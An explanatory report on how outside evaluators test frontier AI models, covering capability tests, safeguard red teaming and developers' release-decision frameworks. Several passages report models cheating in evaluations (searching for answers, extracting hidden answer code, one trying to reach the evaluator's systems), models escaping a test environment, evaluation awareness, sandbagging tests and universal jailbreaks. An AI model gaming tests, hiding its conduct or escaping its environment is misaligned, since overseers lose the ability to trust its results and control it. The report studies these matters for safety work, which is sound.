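# Frontier model evaluation, red teaming and AI-assisted cyber defence as combined services

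## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what do they sell?

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Outside evaluators, which may be charities, companies or government institutes, test these models but do not build them. They measure a model's ability to cause or assist serious harm, try to break its safeguards, and report to the developer and often, in some form, to the public. Several also sell security tools or help developers build defences.

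Demand for outside testing grew sharply in 2026. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### The services

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it has help to perform at its best. This help, called elicitation, includes careful prompts, software tools, a large computing budget and repeated attempts, since a model that fails a task on the first try may succeed on the tenth. Evaluators use elicitation because they want to know what a determined misuser could get the model to do.

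In April 2026 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had one week of access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version scored 52.0% on SecureBio's 322-question test of practical virology and beat every human expert who had taken it (experts often answer only a subset of the questions).

A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as trained refusal, a filter, monitoring or restricted access. One safeguard, the filter on biological content, was off during SecureBio's week of testing because the testers wanted to see what the model could do without it.

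In red teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find failures before an adversary does. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before Britain's AI Security Institute took its present name in February 2025, uses the term more loosely for sessions in which experts probe a model by hand to test either its abilities or its safeguards. SecureBio also did red teaming in this looser sense when three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two versions of GPT-5.5. The biologists found the refusals fairly robust, though rewording a request sometimes weakened them, and had not systematically tested whether a motivated user could get round them. The assessment is much better evidence of the model's knowledge than of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

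A defensive product is a tool or service that uses AI to find, fix, detect or block security failures for a customer, which may be a bank or hospital that has never trained a model.

### The harms that count as catastrophic

Evaluators test for many harms, including psychological manipulation and help with ordinary crime. The catastrophic harms are a smaller group: a large-scale cyberattack, the use of biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. The AI Security Institute prioritised cyber, chemical and biological misuse because the damage could be especially large.

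In misuse, a person wants the harm and the model helps, but loss of control needs no such person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems broadly more capable than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and it thinks this could happen without anyone intending it. Evaluators testing for misuse ask what a model can do and whether it will refuse. For loss of control, they must also ask what an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer with some independence) might do that nobody told it to, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it. Hacking skill matters for both risks, since a model that can break into a network for a criminal can also use that skill without being asked.

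### The providers

The field is small, and developers tend to turn to the same organisations. By mid-October 2026 Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

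Their legal forms range from charity to listed company. METR is a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity, according to its *Privacy Notice*. The research group FAR.AI is also a 501(c)(3), and its page *We are committed to transparency* sets out its accounts and its rules on paid work. Transluce describes itself as a non-profit research lab. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, according to its *About Us* page, which means it can take investment and make a profit while its charter commits it to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced its change to this form in January, saying a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand it foresaw for safety research and evaluation.

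Apollo looks for scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while appearing to share its developer's. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

The two government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI began setting up joint testing with CAISI when both were still called AI safety institutes.

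| Provider | Legal form | Main risks tested | Sells anything besides evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Private company with venture-capital investors | Misuse of models for cyberattack; models' resistance to attack | Yes: defences for AI systems |
| METR | Nonprofit | Loss of control over AI agents | No product; a small technical-assistance contract with the European AI Office |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming | Yes: tools that monitor AI agents |
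| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological misuse and the safeguards against it | Separate work on pathogen detection, with grant support |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Unintended behaviour of AI agents | Supplies Docent, software for analysing what agents do |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Faults that show in a model's internal workings | Yes: an interpretability platform and help with model design |
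| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Weak safeguards; harmful persuasion and other misuse | Yes: consulting, including for developers |
| Accenture, through Faculty | Listed company | Resistance to attack; whether models behave as intended | Yes: general consulting and technology services |
| AISI | UK government body | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; autonomous action; safeguards | No; it gives away its testing software, Inspect |
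| CAISI | US government body | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | No |

The organisations with a "yes" in the last column do very different amounts of business. FAR.AI caps its income from for-profit developers at 10% of its total revenue. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* says that its commercial product, Watcher, monitors trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) each month for companies that use AI agents. When Apollo changed its legal form, it promised a separate product arm. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that the team that builds monitors has a research half and a product half that feed into each other, and that the team publishes findings to help developers improve their monitors.

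Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic chose it as an evaluator. More than 25 organisations have used Transluce's tool Docent, and Transluce lists both developers (Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and evaluators (METR and Apollo) among them. If a developer and its evaluator both rely on Docent, a flaw in the tool could mislead both.

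SecureBio's other work is for the public's benefit. SecureBio runs pathogen detection under separate leadership and on a separate budget from model evaluation, according to a statement reproduced on the job site Simplify.

### How the services are meant to lower the risk

An evaluation reduces risk when someone acts on its results. If testers find that a model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developer can make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If they find that it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer can disclose the problem or delay the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the decision to release. OpenAI uses outside assessments to supplement its own and publishes summaries of some in its system cards, documents that describe a model's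 tests, risks and safeguards.

Outside testing can inform more than release decisions. Developers use their newest models internally, and METR has run a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as outlined on its *Why donate?* page. AISI also wants repeated tests so that ministers can track how models' abilities and safeguards change and adjust their response.

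An evaluation is useful only if its result holds outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results apply much beyond the settings of the test. Errors also tend to understate what a model can do. If a model completes a dangerous task, testers know that it can, provided that the task was realistic and they scored it correctly, but if it fails, they may simply not have helped it enough. For reasons like these, AISI judged the science too immature for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

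Evaluators also need access and time. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access and that tighter security at developers will make it harder to get. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week. At AISI, an automated check takes one to two weeks from start to report, and the deepest tier of testing, with full expert red teaming and sometimes studies of how much the model helps human users, can take several weeks.

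Finally, someone must decide before testing which results would be too dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. AISI aims to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and define in advance which scores would cross it. Without that definition, a developer can decide that an alarming score is tolerable after seeing it.

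Red teamers get past a model's safeguards and tell the developer how, so that the developer can close the gap before an adversary finds it. FAR.AI's page *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* gives this as the purpose of its testing, and describes a case in which FAR.AI tested again after reporting a problem. In July 2025 it reported that it was easy to get leading models to try to persuade people of harmful things. When it tested newer models in February 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. So safeguards can improve a great deal within months, but it is unclear whether FAR.AI's first report contributed. The developers may already have been working on the problem, and the report evidently was not enough to fix Google's model.

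Repairing models through outside testing depends heavily on the attackers' skill. FAR.AI built a new attack on systems that stack several filters, and it succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks had never succeeded. A less inventive team would have judged the same filters sound. The developer must also receive the findings before the public does, so FAR.AI may delay publishing a vulnerability until the developer has patched it. It will not withhold findings to spare a company competitive harm.

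The developer must also still control the model for fixes to work. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and malicious users can remove the safeguards from their own copies, which later patches won't reach. Red teamers have since turned to safeguards that the public never sees. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacks on the monitors that developers run internally.

Defensive products try to make the target harder to hit, whatever model the attacker uses. They can therefore help even when the attack comes from an open-weight model or from a developer that nobody has tested. Armadin, an American company, sells a swarm of AI agents that act like hackers to find weaknesses in a customer's systems, according to Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026). The company says the agents check which weaknesses an intruder could exploit, and the platform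 then helps the customer fix them (Help Net Security, *Armadin secures $189.9 million to counter AI-driven cyber threats*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation* (2026) reported in December that Method Security, which also builds AI tools that test defences the way attackers would, had just raised $140 million. Funding on this scale shows that investors expect demand, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the products prevent.

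A defensive product lowers catastrophic risk only if the weaknesses it finds are real, customers fix them before attackers find them, and those customers include places where a breach would be disastrous, such as power grids and hospitals. The product must also be kept from attackers. Armadin's chief technology officer told Help Net Security that "we've built the ultimate attacker", which is a selling point, but such a product would be a serious problem if someone stole it. These products address cyberattacks. The nearest equivalent for biological weapons is early detection of pathogens, and for loss of control it is the kind of monitoring Apollo sells.

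### Irregular

Irregular combines all three services. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023, and it was first called Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). In a typical test, the firm instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack in an isolated computer environment, over days or weeks, and scores how effectively it hacks the target. Sometimes the task is impossible, and the score depends on the techniques the model tries. Irregular then recommends safeguards, according to The Indian Express. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says that OpenAI has cited the results in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. The firm also tests how well models withstand attacks on themselves. Its defensive work includes a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, a way of running a model that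 protects sensitive data during use, and it says it is building tools to stop threats wherever people create or deploy AI. The firm has venture-capital owners and about 50 employees. In a September 2026 interview for Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, Nevo said it was improving models' defensive abilities and helping to train them. Irregular may therefore later have to evaluate a model that it helped to make. The interview came weeks after developers had disclosed that models had escaped from Irregular's test environment, and Nevo said the firm was getting more work from the leading developers than before.

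## How does an evaluator test a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards?

A capability evaluation starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might do harm, what they already have and what the AI model would do for them. In one of Irregular's scenarios (the one from which models later escaped), a malicious employee at a medium-sized company wants sensitive data from a production database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the model had to scout the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

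The evaluator then turns the threat model into tasks whose results a program or an expert can check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a target and bring back a hidden string of characters, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out an attack, and the evaluator counts the steps the model completes. In both, the model works through a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, runs its commands and keeps track of what it has done.

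The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to say whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing how well a safeguard holds. A fair comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model. To find the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the best harness available for it, even if that harness suits no other model. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work as the session grew long, so testing it without that feature would have understated its abilities.

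OpenAI is advising the people who evaluate its own models, so the advice deserves some suspicion. But most of it would make those models appear more dangerous in tests. For example, OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, because tests through a bare interface may miss what customers can already do.

### Getting the model to do its best

To test a model's dangerous abilities, the developer often switches off some or all of its safeguards. If a guarded model fails a hacking task, the evaluator can't tell whether it was unable to do it or refused. The difference matters because someone may later get round the safeguards and use the ability. The AI Security Institute runs its capability tests with developers' cyber filters switched off and lets the models use the open internet, as a human attacker would. The public doesn't get models in this state,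 so the results are little guide to what an ordinary user could obtain. A model may still refuse some tasks without the filters, and OpenAI wants evaluators to report how many runs were spoiled by refusals.

A willing model can still score below its ability if the evaluator allows it too few tokens or turns. Testers cap both to keep costs down. Until late 2025 the caps had little effect on results, because most models got stuck early and gained little from a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. When AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens and Irregular raised its cap to 1,000 turns, the newer models kept solving more tasks as the budget grew. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

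The success rate in AISI's tests rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before. Even at the 50-million cap, an average run cost about $10 and none reached $60. The total cost is much higher because an evaluator needs many tasks and several runs of each.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same effect outside cybersecurity, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The models had between ten and a thousand times the usual budgets and could answer more than once. Larger budgets helped substantially in cybersecurity, on hard mathematics and on a broad test of expert knowledge, and less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed cap can miss much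 of the progress from one generation to the next. The methods were deliberately simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a curve showing how success changes with budget. If the curve is still rising at the budget cap, the last point is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately limit how many tokens a model can use. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over several years. It reports the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it can complete with a given reliability. Under the token limit, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert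 16 minutes.

The human completion times behind this measure are rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, the results can show that it is very capable but not where it would start to fail.

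### Scoring difficulty: Irregular's SOLVE

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. An evaluator can measure difficulty by having people attempt the tasks, for instance in a hacking competition, but each new task then needs a new group of competitors. Irregular uses structured judgement instead. Its *Introducing SOLVE* presents Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits, a system that uses a questionnaire and a set of formulas to turn an expert's answers about a challenge into a difficulty score from 0 to 10.

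The expert scores four things: how hard the code is to read and analyse, how hard the vulnerability is to find, how hard it is to write a working exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. The formula keeps the total close to the highest of the four, because a solver who can't do the hardest part can't complete the challenge. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve a challenge that scores below 4. Scores from 7 to 8.9 call for an expert, and higher scores call for the best in the field. Irregular wants to be able to say that a model reliably solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7.

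Irregular tested SOLVE by scoring 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, a competition run by Australian university societies. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it. These two measures shared 88% of their variation with each other, so no score could be expected to do much better. The result is good, but the sample is small and Irregular chose and scored the challenges itself after the competition, so an independent repetition would make it more convincing.

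SOLVE's difficulty levels describe how hard a challenge is for people. Irregular concedes that different things may be hard for models, and that two experts may score the same challenge differently. An expert must also know the vulnerability in advance to score a challenge, so SOLVE cannot grade a search for undiscovered flaws. Despite these limits, Anthropic used SOLVE in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*.

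Real intrusions involve more than finding and exploiting bugs, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to whole attack scenarios. It adds reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. The authors of a scenario split it into steps and score each capability at each step before they test any model, and a colleague reviews the scores. A step's score is

ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)),

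where the c's are the scores of the n = 5 capabilities other than planning. Each point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential rise in difficulty, so the hardest capability dominates. A step that needs exploit development at 3.0 and stealth at 1.9 scores 3.2. The same formula combines the steps, and a fifth of the planning score goes on top. Irregular scored a published imitation of a Russian espionage operation at 5.4, of which planning contributed 0.84.

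Irregular says it runs at least thousands of simulations before a release and typically delivers results in 48 to 72 hours. It tests the model that the developer intends to release and at least one other as a baseline. A success rate is hard to judge without a baseline. If a model that anyone can already use performs just as well on the same tasks, the new one adds less risk. Evaluators can also use baselines to track open-weight models, which no developer controls after release. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the institute's narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February.

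### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a version of the model saved later in its training, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

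It would be natural to conclude that the success rate had doubled. Ten attempts are too few for that. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with an observed result. For a success share p in n attempts, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, the centre of the interval is 35.6% and it reaches 24.8 points to either side.

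| Model on "The Last Ones" | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, as later reported | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap widely. If the two were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to detect a true rise from 30% to 60% with reasonable confidence. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 attempts with Mythos Preview's 3 in 10. OpenAI's model may well have been close behind, but a difference of one run cannot show that it was, or that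 Mythos Preview was ahead at all.

Even so, these few runs show that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can complete the attack. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would occasionally fail ten times in a row. The number of completed steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it. Mythos Preview's earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

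The later checkpoint also did better on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint never finished. AISI warned against reading much into the earlier checkpoint's failure because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network.

The exact success rate may not matter much to an attacker who can keep trying. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval for the earlier checkpoint, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time. Irregular has proposed measuring whether such an attack is affordable by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Both calculations assume that a failed attempt has no consequence for the attacker beyond the money spent. The Wilson interval covers only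 chance variation across repeated attempts on this one network, and another company's network could be easier or harder to attack.

### Cheating

A model can also score higher than its abilities justify by taking a shortcut that the task's scope or rules forbid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, calls this cheating, without implying that the model means to deceive. Common forms include searching the internet for a solution and attacking a system that is not the target.

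Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. Rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI did not find that more capable models clearly cheated more, and suspects that training methods explain much of the difference between models. In one misconfigured task that was impossible to complete, the model kept trying until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

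AISI counted the attempts using an automated monitor, a language model that read the record of each run. The monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

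AISI also manually reviews the records behind every published capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated those results. That is reassuring about the results on "The Last Ones", although reviewers can only rule out cheating they would recognise. The review also takes time that a commercial evaluator may not have. Irregular says manual review is still necessary but not sufficient, given the volume of its logs.

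When cheating is frequent enough, it can make a measurement nearly useless. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count such runs:

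| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three ways to score a cheating run is satisfactory. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task fairly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the resulting interval extends beyond a year of continuous work.

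METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's highest capability threshold for self-improvement. METR relied on the general trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may be right, but the independent test could not establish it, and part of the evidence came from the company being evaluated.

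The problem was smaller with an earlier model. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the false successes. OpenAI sensibly concludes that evaluators should publish which successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The worry for capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid the consequences of a good score. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release.

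GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, scoring 99.6% to 100%. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found at least moderate signs in 52% of these runs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. It found such signs in 0% of comparison runs without the threat.

The high scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not deliberately underperform on these questions. They are weaker evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, since a model acting to appear trustworthy would also answer correctly. Apollo could detect the suspicion only because OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning, which can leave out a lot, as AISI's findings on cheating show.

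METR faced a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasoned about its test environment. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. A future model that appeared much better behaved could therefore worry METR more, since it might only have learned to avoid detection.

### From the score to the real world

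Even a valid score measures performance only in a simulation. AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, a failed attempt that set off an alarm might lead the security team to lock the attacker out, which would undermine the assumption that an attacker can try again. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

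Other differences mean the tests may understate what an attacker could do with these models. AISI's models worked without human help, while a criminal gang could correct a model's mistakes. Performance was also still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI plans to add monitoring and incident response to its ranges, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy to show which of the best models is more capable. A model's failure on a defended range would also be more informative, because defenders might have caused it.

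Tests of biological abilities are further from the real threat than cyber tests are. In a cyber range, a model can carry out a close imitation of an attack, and a program can confirm that it worked. Evaluators cannot responsibly have a model help make a dangerous pathogen to see whether it succeeds, so they use proxy tests. The AI Security Institute reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio's virology questions for GPT-5.5 were also a proxy test.

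These results show that a model could supply knowledge a person lacks. Making a biological weapon would also take materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written test can't measure how far good advice makes up for a lack of skill. A more realistic test would give novices a harmless laboratory task and compare those who had the model's help with those who did not, but it would take far longer than a written test.

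Scoring is also less certain, because someone must judge whether a protocol would work, whereas a captured flag is either right or wrong. McFadyen and colleagues faced a similar problem in medicine and had another language model grade the answers against criteria written by physicians. A high score in biology is therefore good reason for caution, but it supports a less specific conclusion than a completed attack on a range.

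### Attacking the safeguards

In safeguard red teaming, the filters go back on and the testers try to get past them. They first agree with the developer on which harms count, which product they will attack and what sort of attacker they will imitate. Developers supply much of this information themselves. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse, and Anthropic gave government testers its list of specific prohibited requests. Testers can work faster with such material, but they may overlook a harm that the developer's definition leaves out.

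The evaluator then sets the attack budget, meaning the time, skill, computing power and inside information that the testers may use. OpenAI's playbook recommends matching it to the adversary. Testers with an afternoon and a list of familiar tricks can show only that the safeguard stops amateurs, while giving them far more resources than any real attacker has may make a small weakness look alarming.

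The testers must then judge how serious each flaw is. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, is worse than a trick that unlocks one answer. Severity also depends on how much skill an attacker needs and whether the developer would notice the attempt. The developer then repairs the flaw and the testers attack again, since a repair may block one example without fixing the underlying weakness.

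The fullest public accounts of this cycle come from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

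AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, attacking its safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or correcting how it enforced its rules. It doesn't say how long these repairs took, so the one-day repair is weak evidence of how long a typical safeguard flaw stays open.

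By the end of that period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test. AISI also had inside information about the safeguards, and some of the flaws it found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

CAISI and AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a range of vulnerabilities, found before and after release, but does not give their number or how long they took to fix. Anthropic patched some of them, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that a patch would not have fixed, so the company redesigned its safeguard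 architecture.

Both accounts come from the companies whose products had the flaws. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that the tests had led to concrete improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did much the same. Since the governments confirmed the work, it probably took place as described, but the public cannot check whether the companies left out slower repairs or unfixed flaws.

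A successful round of repairs does not guarantee that later models will be secure. In 2026 AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It worked on all the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. These safeguards were different from the biological ones of 2025, so the earlier repairs had not necessarily failed. Attack methods had also improved. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems, so a safeguard tested only against attacks devised by people may not have faced the strongest attack available.

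## How do the findings reach the decision to release a model?

An outside evaluator's report is advice to the developer. At OpenAI, an internal committee receives the report along with the company's own test results and makes a recommendation, and an executive then decides. Anthropic also makes its own release decisions. An evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release must therefore persuade someone inside the company, and outsiders often can't tell whether the evaluator succeeded.

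### OpenAI's decision chain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by letting criminals automate attacks that now require skilled people. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

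OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous ability being tested. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", which include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. OpenAI commissions an outside capability evaluation only if it judges that the release needs deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available.

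The results of the automated tests go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. It also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score alone does not decide the outcome. This discretion allows the group to discount a faulty test, but the group could also use it to explain away an unwelcome score.

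If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or calls for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but does not have to.

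OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without waiting for it. It also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Only the board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports.

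The advisory group can't stop a release that the chief executive wants, but the board can. The framework describes no direct way for an outside evaluator to take a worrying result to the board.

After a major release, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise them. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, but the framework doesn't promise one to the public, so a reader of a system card may not learn if an executive overruled the group. In a May 2026 document relating its practices to new legal duties, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

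### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic calls its equivalent the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive made the final decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The policy tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, much as OpenAI's does.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on published roadmaps of planned safety work and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. It also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

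### What developers want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, names three uses of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

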